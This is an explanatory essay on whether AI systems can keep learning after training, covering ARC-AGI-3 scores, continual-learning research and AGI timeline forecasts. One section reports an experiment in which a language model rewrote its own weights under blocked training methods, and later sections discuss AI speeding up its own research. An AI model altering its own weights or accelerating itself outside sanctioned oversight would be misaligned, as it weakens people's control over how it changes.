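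OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and summarised older material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again every turn.

The foundation found the same effect with GPT-6 Astra. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while OpenAI's also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness.

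In-context learning depends on what remains in the context, so this is a real difference in the ability to learn. An employee who forgot her reasoning after each decision and had only short notes would also improve slowly. Which score is fairer depends on the purpose of the test. The standard setup allows a direct comparison between companies, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should manage with its own notes. But testing a company's product with the memory it normally has better shows what that product can learn.

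Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the higher score relied on software that rival developers cannot use. This objection is weak because each company can supply its own software. The Decoder reports that Chollet applies a different standard, accepting general settings available to every customer but ruling out software that contains knowledge of the benchmark.

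Early tests support that rule. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on games those researchers had not seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The harness contained a strategy that suited some games, and the model could not devise a new one for the rest.

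### How much did size, reasoning and practice contribute?

Making language models larger has improved their ability to learn unfamiliar tasks less than enthusiasm about GPT-3 would suggest. Models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024, but the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for them. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that even in March 2026, the newest models did poorly on these puzzles when they had to answer without reasoning first. If scale alone had produced a general ability to learn from examples, these puzzles should have been among the first that models solved.

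Some very small systems have done surprisingly well. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, less than a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Nicky Case and Nora Danger built a program with no neural network, which searches for the shortest set of rules that explains the examples. They report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each.

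In the 2026 competition, the company Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on private ARC-AGI-3 games. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), entries had to run offline on a single graphics chip within nine hours. However, the entrants knew what kind of game to expect and could design their systems for it. Their results show that ARC games do not require a huge model, but also that a high score can come from preparation.

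Reasoning made a clearer difference. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first language models to make real progress on ARC-AGI-1. A model that reasons can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails.

Longer reasoning also helped Astra when its memory was poor. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, though the lowest settings did not follow this pattern. With OpenAI's harness, which let the model keep its earlier conclusions, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so thinking longer about each move added little.

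GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to explain. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in six weeks. The harness cannot account for that eightfold rise. A larger model, better training for reasoning and practice on similar games could each have contributed, but the published results do not separate their effects.

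### Are developers training for the test?

Developers can easily train a model on large numbers of ARC puzzles. They can have a model invent and solve new puzzles, use a program to check the answers, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few new ones will be unfamiliar to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* says the ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it.

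The ARC Prize Foundation's best evidence that models have been trained on ARC material comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers, so it had evidently seen ARC material in training. This doesn't show how much that exposure raised its score, since a model that has seen many ARC puzzles still has to solve each new one.

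The foundation also argues that current models reason well only where they have enough background knowledge and where a program can check their answers during training. ARC puzzles meet both conditions. On this view, the rise from 3% to 90% on ARC-AGI-2 shows how quickly developers can extend models' reasoning to one more area. The results at ARC-AGI-3's launch fit this account, since leading models had become good at the older puzzles but very little of that ability carried over to games. Poor memory was only part of the problem, because even a threefold gain like GPT-5.6 Sol's would have left Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.5%.

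The main evidence that more flexible learning has emerged is that GPT-6 Astra then mastered nearly all of the private games, which are deliberately different from the public ones. The foundation also rejects a game if a single program could too easily solve both it and another game. GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan several moves ahead. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, described the result as a step change in how efficiently a model learns to handle new environments.

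Some evidence also comes from outside ARC. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*. The game was released after the model's training data ended, so the data could not have included a guide to it, though they probably included a great deal about the original game.

Both accounts are probably partly right. Practice on thousands of different games could teach a model general habits, such as testing one key at a time, that also work in unfamiliar games. People acquire such habits from childhood play. But Chollet's definition takes that experience into account, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts the actions a model takes in a new game, regardless of how many games it played before.

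The speed of this progress is encouraging for premise 3. Developers supplied what the models of March 2026 lacked for these games within six months, using new training and better memory management on top of existing designs. The games therefore required no breakthrough as large as the Transformer. It's less clear that the same approach will work where practice is harder to generate.

### From puzzle games to work

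An ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules, a definite way to win and no randomness, and people typically spend seven or eight minutes on one. ARC Prize cites the fixed rules and the definite way to win as reasons not to call Astra AGI. Most jobs are less clearly defined, and employees have to retain what they learn, whereas Astra's notes on one game do not change its weights. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

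Physical work adds other difficulties because objects slip and every attempt takes real time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That rate shows impressive skill, although one failure in 25 would be a lot on a busy line. It is weak evidence of learning because it does not account for how much the robot had practiced with those parts. A test closer to Wozniak's coffee challenge would give the robot parts it had never handled and count how many attempts it needed to reach 96%.

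## Can AI systems keep learning after training?

Some experimental language models can keep learning after training, but nobody has shown one that improves at a job for months while keeping its old skills. Most of the progress so far has come from new training methods. More computing power has helped researchers test those methods and sometimes improves the results, but a larger model of the usual kind still has fixed weights once its developer releases it.

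### Why developers freeze the weights

Freezing the weights gives every user the same model, which the developer has already checked. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said freezing keeps a language model's knowledge correct, because people correct it before release and it doesn't change afterward.

Developers also freeze the weights because further training on new data works badly. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues explain in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that the new data usually change the network either too much or too little. The usual solution is to discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. If the new data add 1% to the old, retraining from scratch requires processing about a hundred times as much data as training on the new data alone.

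A model with only two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it predicts how many days a parcel will take by adding the first weight if the parcel is going abroad and the second if the sender posts it at a weekend. It trains first on weekday parcels going abroad, which take four days, so the first weight rises to 4 and the second stays at 0.

The model then trains only on weekend parcels going abroad, which take six days. Its prediction of four days is two days too low. Both weights contribute equally to the prediction, so training raises each by 1, to 5 and 1. The model is now right about weekend parcels, but its prediction for weekday ones has risen from four days to five.

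This is catastrophic forgetting on a small scale. Weights of 4 and 2 would have been right for both kinds of parcel, so the model had enough capacity to handle both. Training would have reached those weights if the second set of examples had included some weekday parcels. For a large network, mixing in old examples means storing them and using more compute to process them again.

### Networks can also lose the ability to learn

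A network that trains on one task after another may also get worse at learning new ones, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured it using ImageNet photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Each task was to tell two kinds apart, such as cats and houses, which made about half a million tasks possible. They trained the network on 1,200 images for each task, tested it on 200 others, and moved on to the next pair.

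The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. On early tasks it classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some settings it did worse.

In a second test, the researchers trained the network on 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time, and compared it with a fresh network trained on the same images. The earlier training helped at first but hurt after 40 kinds, and by the end the network's accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh one's. Forgetting could not explain this, because the old images stayed in the training data.

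Learning can break down even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt.

Inside these networks, many units had stopped responding or had become too similar to one another. A network's random starting weights give its units a variety of responses, and long training uses up that variety. Dohare and colleagues restored it with continual backpropagation, which is ordinary training plus the occasional replacement of a unit that contributes little. They track each unit's usefulness, *u*, with a running average:

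*u* ← 0.99 *u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|.

Here *h* is the unit's output and Σ|*w*| is the total size of the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit scores low if its output is rarely strong or its outgoing weights are small.

When the program replaces a unit, it gives the incoming connections new random weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so the new unit does not disturb the network's answers. It then exempts the unit from replacement for a while, because its usefulness starts at zero and it would otherwise be replaced next. In the test with 100 kinds of image, the program replaced one of the 512 units in the last hidden layer about once every 200 updates.

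This eliminated the loss of plasticity in that test and gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks. Weight decay, the technique that helped Kim and colleagues get more from limited text, also preserved plasticity in many cases. But it made the walking robot's network weights so small that the robot never settled on a good way to move.

Dohare and colleagues also tried larger networks on a series of tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits differently. Networks with 10,000 units per layer lost less plasticity than networks with 100, but they still lost some within 150 tasks, so more computing power only delayed the problem. In other tests, a change to the training method removed it with little extra computation.

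The researchers estimate that a study to find and check such a change needs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training one network, which made a similar study of large language models infeasible. They studied plasticity rather than forgetting, so their results do not show that continual backpropagation protects old skills.

### Patel's argument from the job

Patel argued in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, more than because of raw intelligence. In December he described a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that developers could easily train a model to do that.

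Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because another laboratory may prepare its slides differently and the biologist's work includes many other small tasks that require judgement. A human assistant could learn them from a few explanations and some practice, but building a training program for each would cost more than it was worth.

For the same reason, he takes the companies' decision to train AI systems in advance to use browsers and spreadsheets as a sign that no human-like learner is close. The companies spend heavily on this training, paying doctors and other experts to write questions and model answers, and a supply chain of firms builds practice environments.

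Patel accepts that it can be cheaper to train a model once to use common tools, but says most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. Some people reply that AI companies need only build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to make machines learn efficiently. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so companies that train models to make them must be expecting to sell that skill.

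The spending is good evidence that the companies are not counting on a human-like learner within the next year or two. It is much weaker evidence about the following decade, because a company that thought such a learner might arrive in five years would still want to sell spreadsheet skills in the meantime.

Patel's robotics example is more relevant to premise 3. People can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little training, so he concludes that robotics mostly lacks the right algorithm. But the operator supplies the computing power of a human brain as well as a human way of learning, so the example shows that the robot's body is good enough but not how much computing power its controller would need.

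### Could notes and fine-tuning be enough?

A model might be able to keep learning without changing its weights if it kept a full record of its work in its context or in files that it reads again later. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model can gain from keeping its earlier reasoning. Storage may not be a great obstacle. An employee who reads and writes 20,000 words a day would get through about 2.5 million words, or 3.3 million tokens, in six months of work. Researchers have already tested experimental models on texts of 10 million tokens.

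Turning the record into skill is harder. Patel used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which condensed long sessions into summaries. He found that it often undid an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Better summaries might prevent that mistake, but people can't put everything they learn into words.

Javed agrees that some knowledge can stay in the context but thinks the weights must be able to change too. He gives the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. They can learn to walk again by watching their feet, but this takes two or three years of practice, and written advice to watch their feet would not replace that practice.

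Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies don't offer an easy way to do it. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he regards both as differences of degree.

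Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested that companies might fine-tune their models on data from real jobs every week, and later every day, until better methods replaced this clumsy one.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, already does something similar, according to Javed. It collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and updates the shared weights with the whole batch, which limits how much any single example can damage the model's existing knowledge. This requires plenty of users and computing power but no new kind of architecture. It also makes it harder for the model to learn one programmer's style, because the updates reflect everyone else's too. Most jobs produce only a single stream of experience, with no large batch to protect the old knowledge.

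Greenblatt also replies that a lack of learning on the job is not what holds AI back at most useful tasks. In mid-2025, AI systems could not match a programmer who had three hours for a task, and he blamed this mostly on confusion and poor planning. Models have since become much better at long programming tasks even though their weights stay fixed after release, which supports his view for programming. He allowed that a lack of learning might be what limits AI in Patel's podcast work.

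He also estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation. A machine that learned as efficiently as a brain would therefore get more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning from a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and would be vastly superhuman almost at once. If early versions need far more computation than a brain to learn from each experience, progress would be slower, and hardware would remain a constraint even after somebody found the right method.

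### Sutton and Javed's proposed cure

Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continually. They argue that no developer can teach a system everything in advance, because the world is far more complex than any mind in it. For example, the world contains other minds, and two AI systems of equal size could not each hold a complete model of the other. Sutton told his interviewers, who were investors, that he cared what they were thinking at that moment and could not learn it from any synthetic data.

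A system must therefore rely on rough approximations and adjust them to whatever part of the world it is in. This is a good argument for learning after training, but it doesn't by itself show that the learning must change the model's weights, because a model can also adjust to information in its context.

The argument for changing the weights depends on finding a safe way to do it. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two remedies. The first is to give each weight its own step size, which determines how far the weight moves in response to an error. If the first weight's step size in the parcel example were a hundredth of the second's, training on weekend parcels would end with weights of about 4.02 and 1.98, and the model would be almost exactly right about both kinds of parcel.

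Nobody could set billions of step sizes by hand, so the system must learn them too. This is difficult because a small step size protects a weight from accidental damage but also slows necessary correction. If weekday parcels began to take five days, the protected first weight would be slow to adjust.

The second remedy is to keep generating new units and see which become useful, as continual backpropagation does. Sutton thinks ordinary training, which improves existing units in small steps, is too slow to produce a steady supply of new concepts.

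He and Javed hope to combine the two remedies within a couple of years. Continual deep learning was the second of twelve steps in Sutton's 2022 research plan, and in 2026 he still described it as work to be done. Experiments by Dohare and colleagues support the remedy for lost plasticity, but the remedy for forgetting is still a proposal.

The plan also needs a lot of computation. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new language model from scratch rather than switch an existing one to the new algorithms, because the model has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. He expects the first results to be worse than those of current models, and thinks large companies are too committed to their products to accept that.

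Sutton and Javed also count on computation becoming more energy-efficient. Their goal is a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, as a brain does. Javed says this is impossible today because storing the weights alone would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a hundredfold improvement in ten years. A system that needs 2,000 watts now would then need only 20.

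Chips have recently improved more slowly, by about 28% a year in operations per joule. At that rate, 2,000 watts would fall to about 170 in ten years. Missing the target by this much would hardly matter for premise 3, since a human-like learner that used 170 watts would still be cheap to run.

### Memories that change at different speeds

Google researchers have tried to change the architecture of language models so that some weights keep learning while others stay stable. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare current models to people with amnesia who can't form new long-term memories. A model can use what is in its context and what it learned in training, but nothing from its context is stored in its weights.

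The Hope design adds blocks of weights that update at different intervals. One block might change after every few hundred tokens and another after many thousands. The frequently updated blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slower ones retain knowledge for longer.

The researchers modified models with three billion and eight billion weights in this way and trained them on a further 15 billion tokens. They then tested them on sorting short texts, such as bank customers' questions, as new categories kept arriving. Hope did better than the same models given the same extra training without the design change, so the improvement came from the new method, though Hope also uses more memory than some alternatives. Making the memory more adaptable by letting the slowest block change more often reduced performance on tests with long documents.

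In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) added sleep periods, during which the model takes in little or no new information. In the first stage, the model activates some unused weights in a slower block. The smaller version of the model then trains the enlarged one to reproduce what the smaller one recently learned. In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice material and receives a reward if training on that material improves it.

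One test of consolidation, the first stage, used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that the models had not seen in training. An ordinary model that studied both in turn through its context lost most of what it had gained. A version of Hope with three stages of consolidation translated almost as well as it did after studying only one language. Conventional fine-tuning made the model forget at least one of the two.

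Another experiment tested whether a model could answer questions about facts from passages it had read earlier but no longer had in its context. The table includes SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training material.

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
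| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on 200 passages improved the score by only 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that simple fine-tuning is not enough. Fine-tuning on material that the model writes for itself works much better, and dreaming accounted for ten of the 14.3 points gained by the full method. Even so, the model got more than half of the questions wrong.

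Both a new method and extra computation contributed to these results, since writing and testing practice material takes computation that ordinary fine-tuning does not need. The added weights mattered less. In a separate test on three mathematics competitions, leaving them out lowered the scores of a model with eight billion weights by only about one percentage point on each.

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes a different method, in which extra computation has a clearer effect. Before the model discards old text from its context, it processes the text several times and stores the result in a set of weights that change as it reads. More passes improved its reasoning about text that was no longer in its context. The tests used modestly sized models on artificial tasks and mathematics problems, so they do not show how well the method would preserve months of experience.

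### A model that edited its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a language model had improved itself without training in the usual sense. The researchers gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its marked answers to practice problems. They let it write programs to change the weights and run itself up to 20 times, but blocked the standard training methods.

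The model submitted an edit in three of the first eight sessions in which a program checked its work on reserved problems, and withdrew from the other five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised accuracy by 4 percentage points.

The larger gain came from adding 0.5 to the same setting in every layer of one type. After this edit, the model more often finished its answer before running out of space. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached its limit, while the edited version stopped and gave the correct answer. The edit seems to have helped the model use mathematics it already knew, which is useful but different from learning a new subject.

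An earlier experiment at MIT supports the same conclusion. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Here too, the edit stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly. Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

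Fan and colleagues also overwrote part of one layer in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model with random numbers, then had the original model repair the copy. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems. The model found the faulty layer by looking for unusually large weights and reduced them, which brought accuracy back to 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. This shows some ability to diagnose a fault, although this one stood out clearly.

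Both the new set-up and the size of the model seem to have mattered. With the same tools, a version with two billion weights made no edits, while versions with four billion and nine billion made random changes that left them unable to solve problems. But this comparison covers only one family of models and very few sessions at each size. The kind of session that produced the largest gains took only a few hours on one graphics chip, so most of the computing went into training a capable model beforehand.

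The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November. Each session started from the original weights, so the reported gains did not accumulate. Nobody yet knows whether a second edit would add to the first or undo it.

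## When do forecasters now expect systems that learn like humans?

Few forecasters have given a date for human-like learning itself, and their dates range from 2026 to 2045. Many more have given dates for related milestones, such as AI that can take over programming or AI research. In November 2026, several of them moved those dates forward to 2027. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems will soon speed up the research still needed to build a human-like learner.

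### Dates for learning itself

Patel set the clearest target in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that after six months would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. He did not derive the date from computing power. He saw no obvious way to build such learning into current models, but he thought seven years was a long time, since OpenAI had released its first GPT model only seven years earlier.

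In December 2025, Patel expected AI companies to release an early form of continual learning in 2026. He thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years, which would put it between 2031 and 2036.

Sutskever gave a wider range in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, telling Patel that it would take five to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a human, which means between 2030 and 2045. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that something important would still be missing. His range is wide because it depends on finding a new idea rather than on hardware. His company is looking for that idea, so he knows the research well but also has a reason to believe it is within reach.

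In a comment on Patel's June essay, Kokotajlo gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028. Both men expected AI to be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish in about 2028. But Kokotajlo thought that by then AI systems that write code would have sped up research so much that an invention due in 2032 at the normal pace would arrive within months.

The earliest date came from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. By any strict standard, that prediction now looks wrong. In late November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 could solve famous open problems in mathematics but could not be his video editor.

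Patel had nevertheless moved his own date to an earlier year. At the start of 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Experts keep learning as they work, so this implies human-like learning, or a substitute for it, about two years before his original date. His estimate moved later and then earlier within 17 months, which suggests the evidence does not yet constrain it much.

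### Dates for related targets

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones. The first is an automated coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

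Neither definition includes learning. An AI system could be worth more than a company's engineers because it is fast and has a lot of knowledge, even if it starts every session with the same weights. Greenblatt expected companies to automate AI research fully before any AI matched the best people at learning on the job.

Two groups have forecast broader targets. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus asks when a single system will pass a set of tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car from instructions.

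Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. He had in mind an AI agent that one could hire like an employee or intern. The interview also touched on the lack of continual learning, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that AI researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

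| Forecaster | Date made | Target | Condition | Median or central date | Requires human-like learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No deliberate slowdown | 2027 | Not necessarily |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | A company goal, not a forecast | March 2028 | Not necessarily |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | None stated | Mid-2028 | No |
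| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | None stated | October 2032 | No |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AI that works like an employee | None stated | About 2035 | Yes |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | None stated | 2040 | Probably |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as defined above | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 | Probably |

The date in the last row would be later without its condition. The experts' median probability of AGI before 2100 was 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40%.

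The targets that seem to require human-like learning have the latest dates. But different people made these forecasts, so the targets may not explain the gap in dates. The AI Futures forecasters, who give the earliest date in the table, also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If they are right, general ability will follow automated research within about a year.

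### Why the length of a task does not measure learning

Forecasts for programming and research often use a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate is 50%. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person a working day. But it does not improve from one task to the next. A tester could measure learning by giving it fifty related tasks in a row and comparing its work on the fiftieth with its work on the first.

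For very long tasks, the two measures may converge. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), argues that AGI would have an infinite time horizon because it could complete tasks of any length. Nobody could prepare a model in advance for everything that comes up in a project lasting several years. But an AI system might finish such a project by dividing it into short tasks and keeping good notes.

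The AI Futures forecasters have struggled to decide what task length would be enough, even for programming. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80%-reliability horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

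Performance on real work also seems to lag behind METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, examines OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Naam argues that this is because benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier. An inability to learn on the job would do the most harm in messy work, but these data do not separate its effect from that of other weaknesses, such as poor planning.

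### If compute growth halves after 2028

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's trend. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, then

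growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute,

where *c* is a constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that *c* is constant because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had used nearly the same methods at every size. Doubling the compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%. The relationship was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They consider this result consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it covers only two families.

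If compute grows at its old rate until the end of 2028 and at half that rate afterwards, the remaining progress takes twice as long in this model. A milestone due at the end of 2030 would slip to the end of 2032. Nobody has shown that human-like learning follows the same rule, but if it did, Patel's original date of mid-2032 would become the end of 2035.

Continued hiring would slightly offset a slowdown in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would slow the growth of the horizon by about 45%, rather than 50%, if the number of researchers kept growing 1.6-fold a year, OpenAI's recent rate. Patel's date would then move to about May 2035.

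Their own projection uses OpenAI's internal spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. Halving the growth rate would cause a shorter delay, so the forecasts imply a sharper slowdown than that. AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests, because it would be further from that level when growth slows. If each increase in compute also helps less than the last, even week-long tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years rather than two.

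However, forecasters who expect compute growth to slow in 2028 can still predict that AI will do month-long tasks in 2027, if they assume a fast enough doubling rate. METR's paper starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Eight doublings would bring that to about 167 hours, or one working month. At the paper's rate of one doubling every 218 days, this would take 4.8 years, until autumn 2029. At the rate Kokotajlo used in April 2026, one doubling every four months, it would take 32 months, until August 2027.

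In his June 2025 essay, Patel expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, because developers could not keep increasing training compute fourfold a year and would already have found the easier improvements to algorithms. If the main obstacle is a missing idea, as Sutskever believes, the fall would probably be smaller.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than the supply of researchers, limits experiments. A million AI researchers would then not speed up progress unless they also had more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

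In November 2026, METR published evidence on this assumption after its researchers had spent three months inside Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The researchers guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that share is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

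*Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo previously gave even odds of reaching it before 2029, and he too now thinks 2027 is likely.

Doubling the pace of progress would bring Patel's original date of mid-2032 forward by almost three years. That date was about 5.6 years away in November 2026, so the remaining progress would take about 2.8 years and end around September 2029, close to his new date. It would end in early 2031 at 1.3 times the old pace and in autumn 2028 at three times. These dates assume that research on learning accelerates as much as AI in general and that the pace does not change again.

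The METR result warrants caution. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. The estimate also concerns general capabilities rather than the ability to learn. The same forecasters had recently overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%.

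Patel now argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already excels at. Current systems are persistent and can connect ideas from distant fields, though they rarely ask profound new questions. He thinks these strengths are enough for AI research, because developers care whether a change makes training more efficient or models smarter, not whether it leads to a beautiful theory. His friend Douglas believes researchers could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, and Patel notes that many knew of attention, its central technique, before 2017.

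One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing what to measure is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered that researchers already have good measures, such as a model's error on new text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Speed at mastering new games does measure learning, but GPT-6 Astra already learns the small games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people typically need, and Patel still cannot use it as a video editor. Automated researchers that optimised for such games might succeed without producing the kind of learner he wants.

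Erdil expects rapid progress but thinks full automation will take much longer. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for video games. But he sees only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

### Are present architectures enough?

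Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the missing kind of learning may not matter. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he gave a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he places in-context learning between a person's short-term and long-term learning.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents the case for this view, which relies on spreading the cost of training over billions of sessions and fitting months of work into a model's context.

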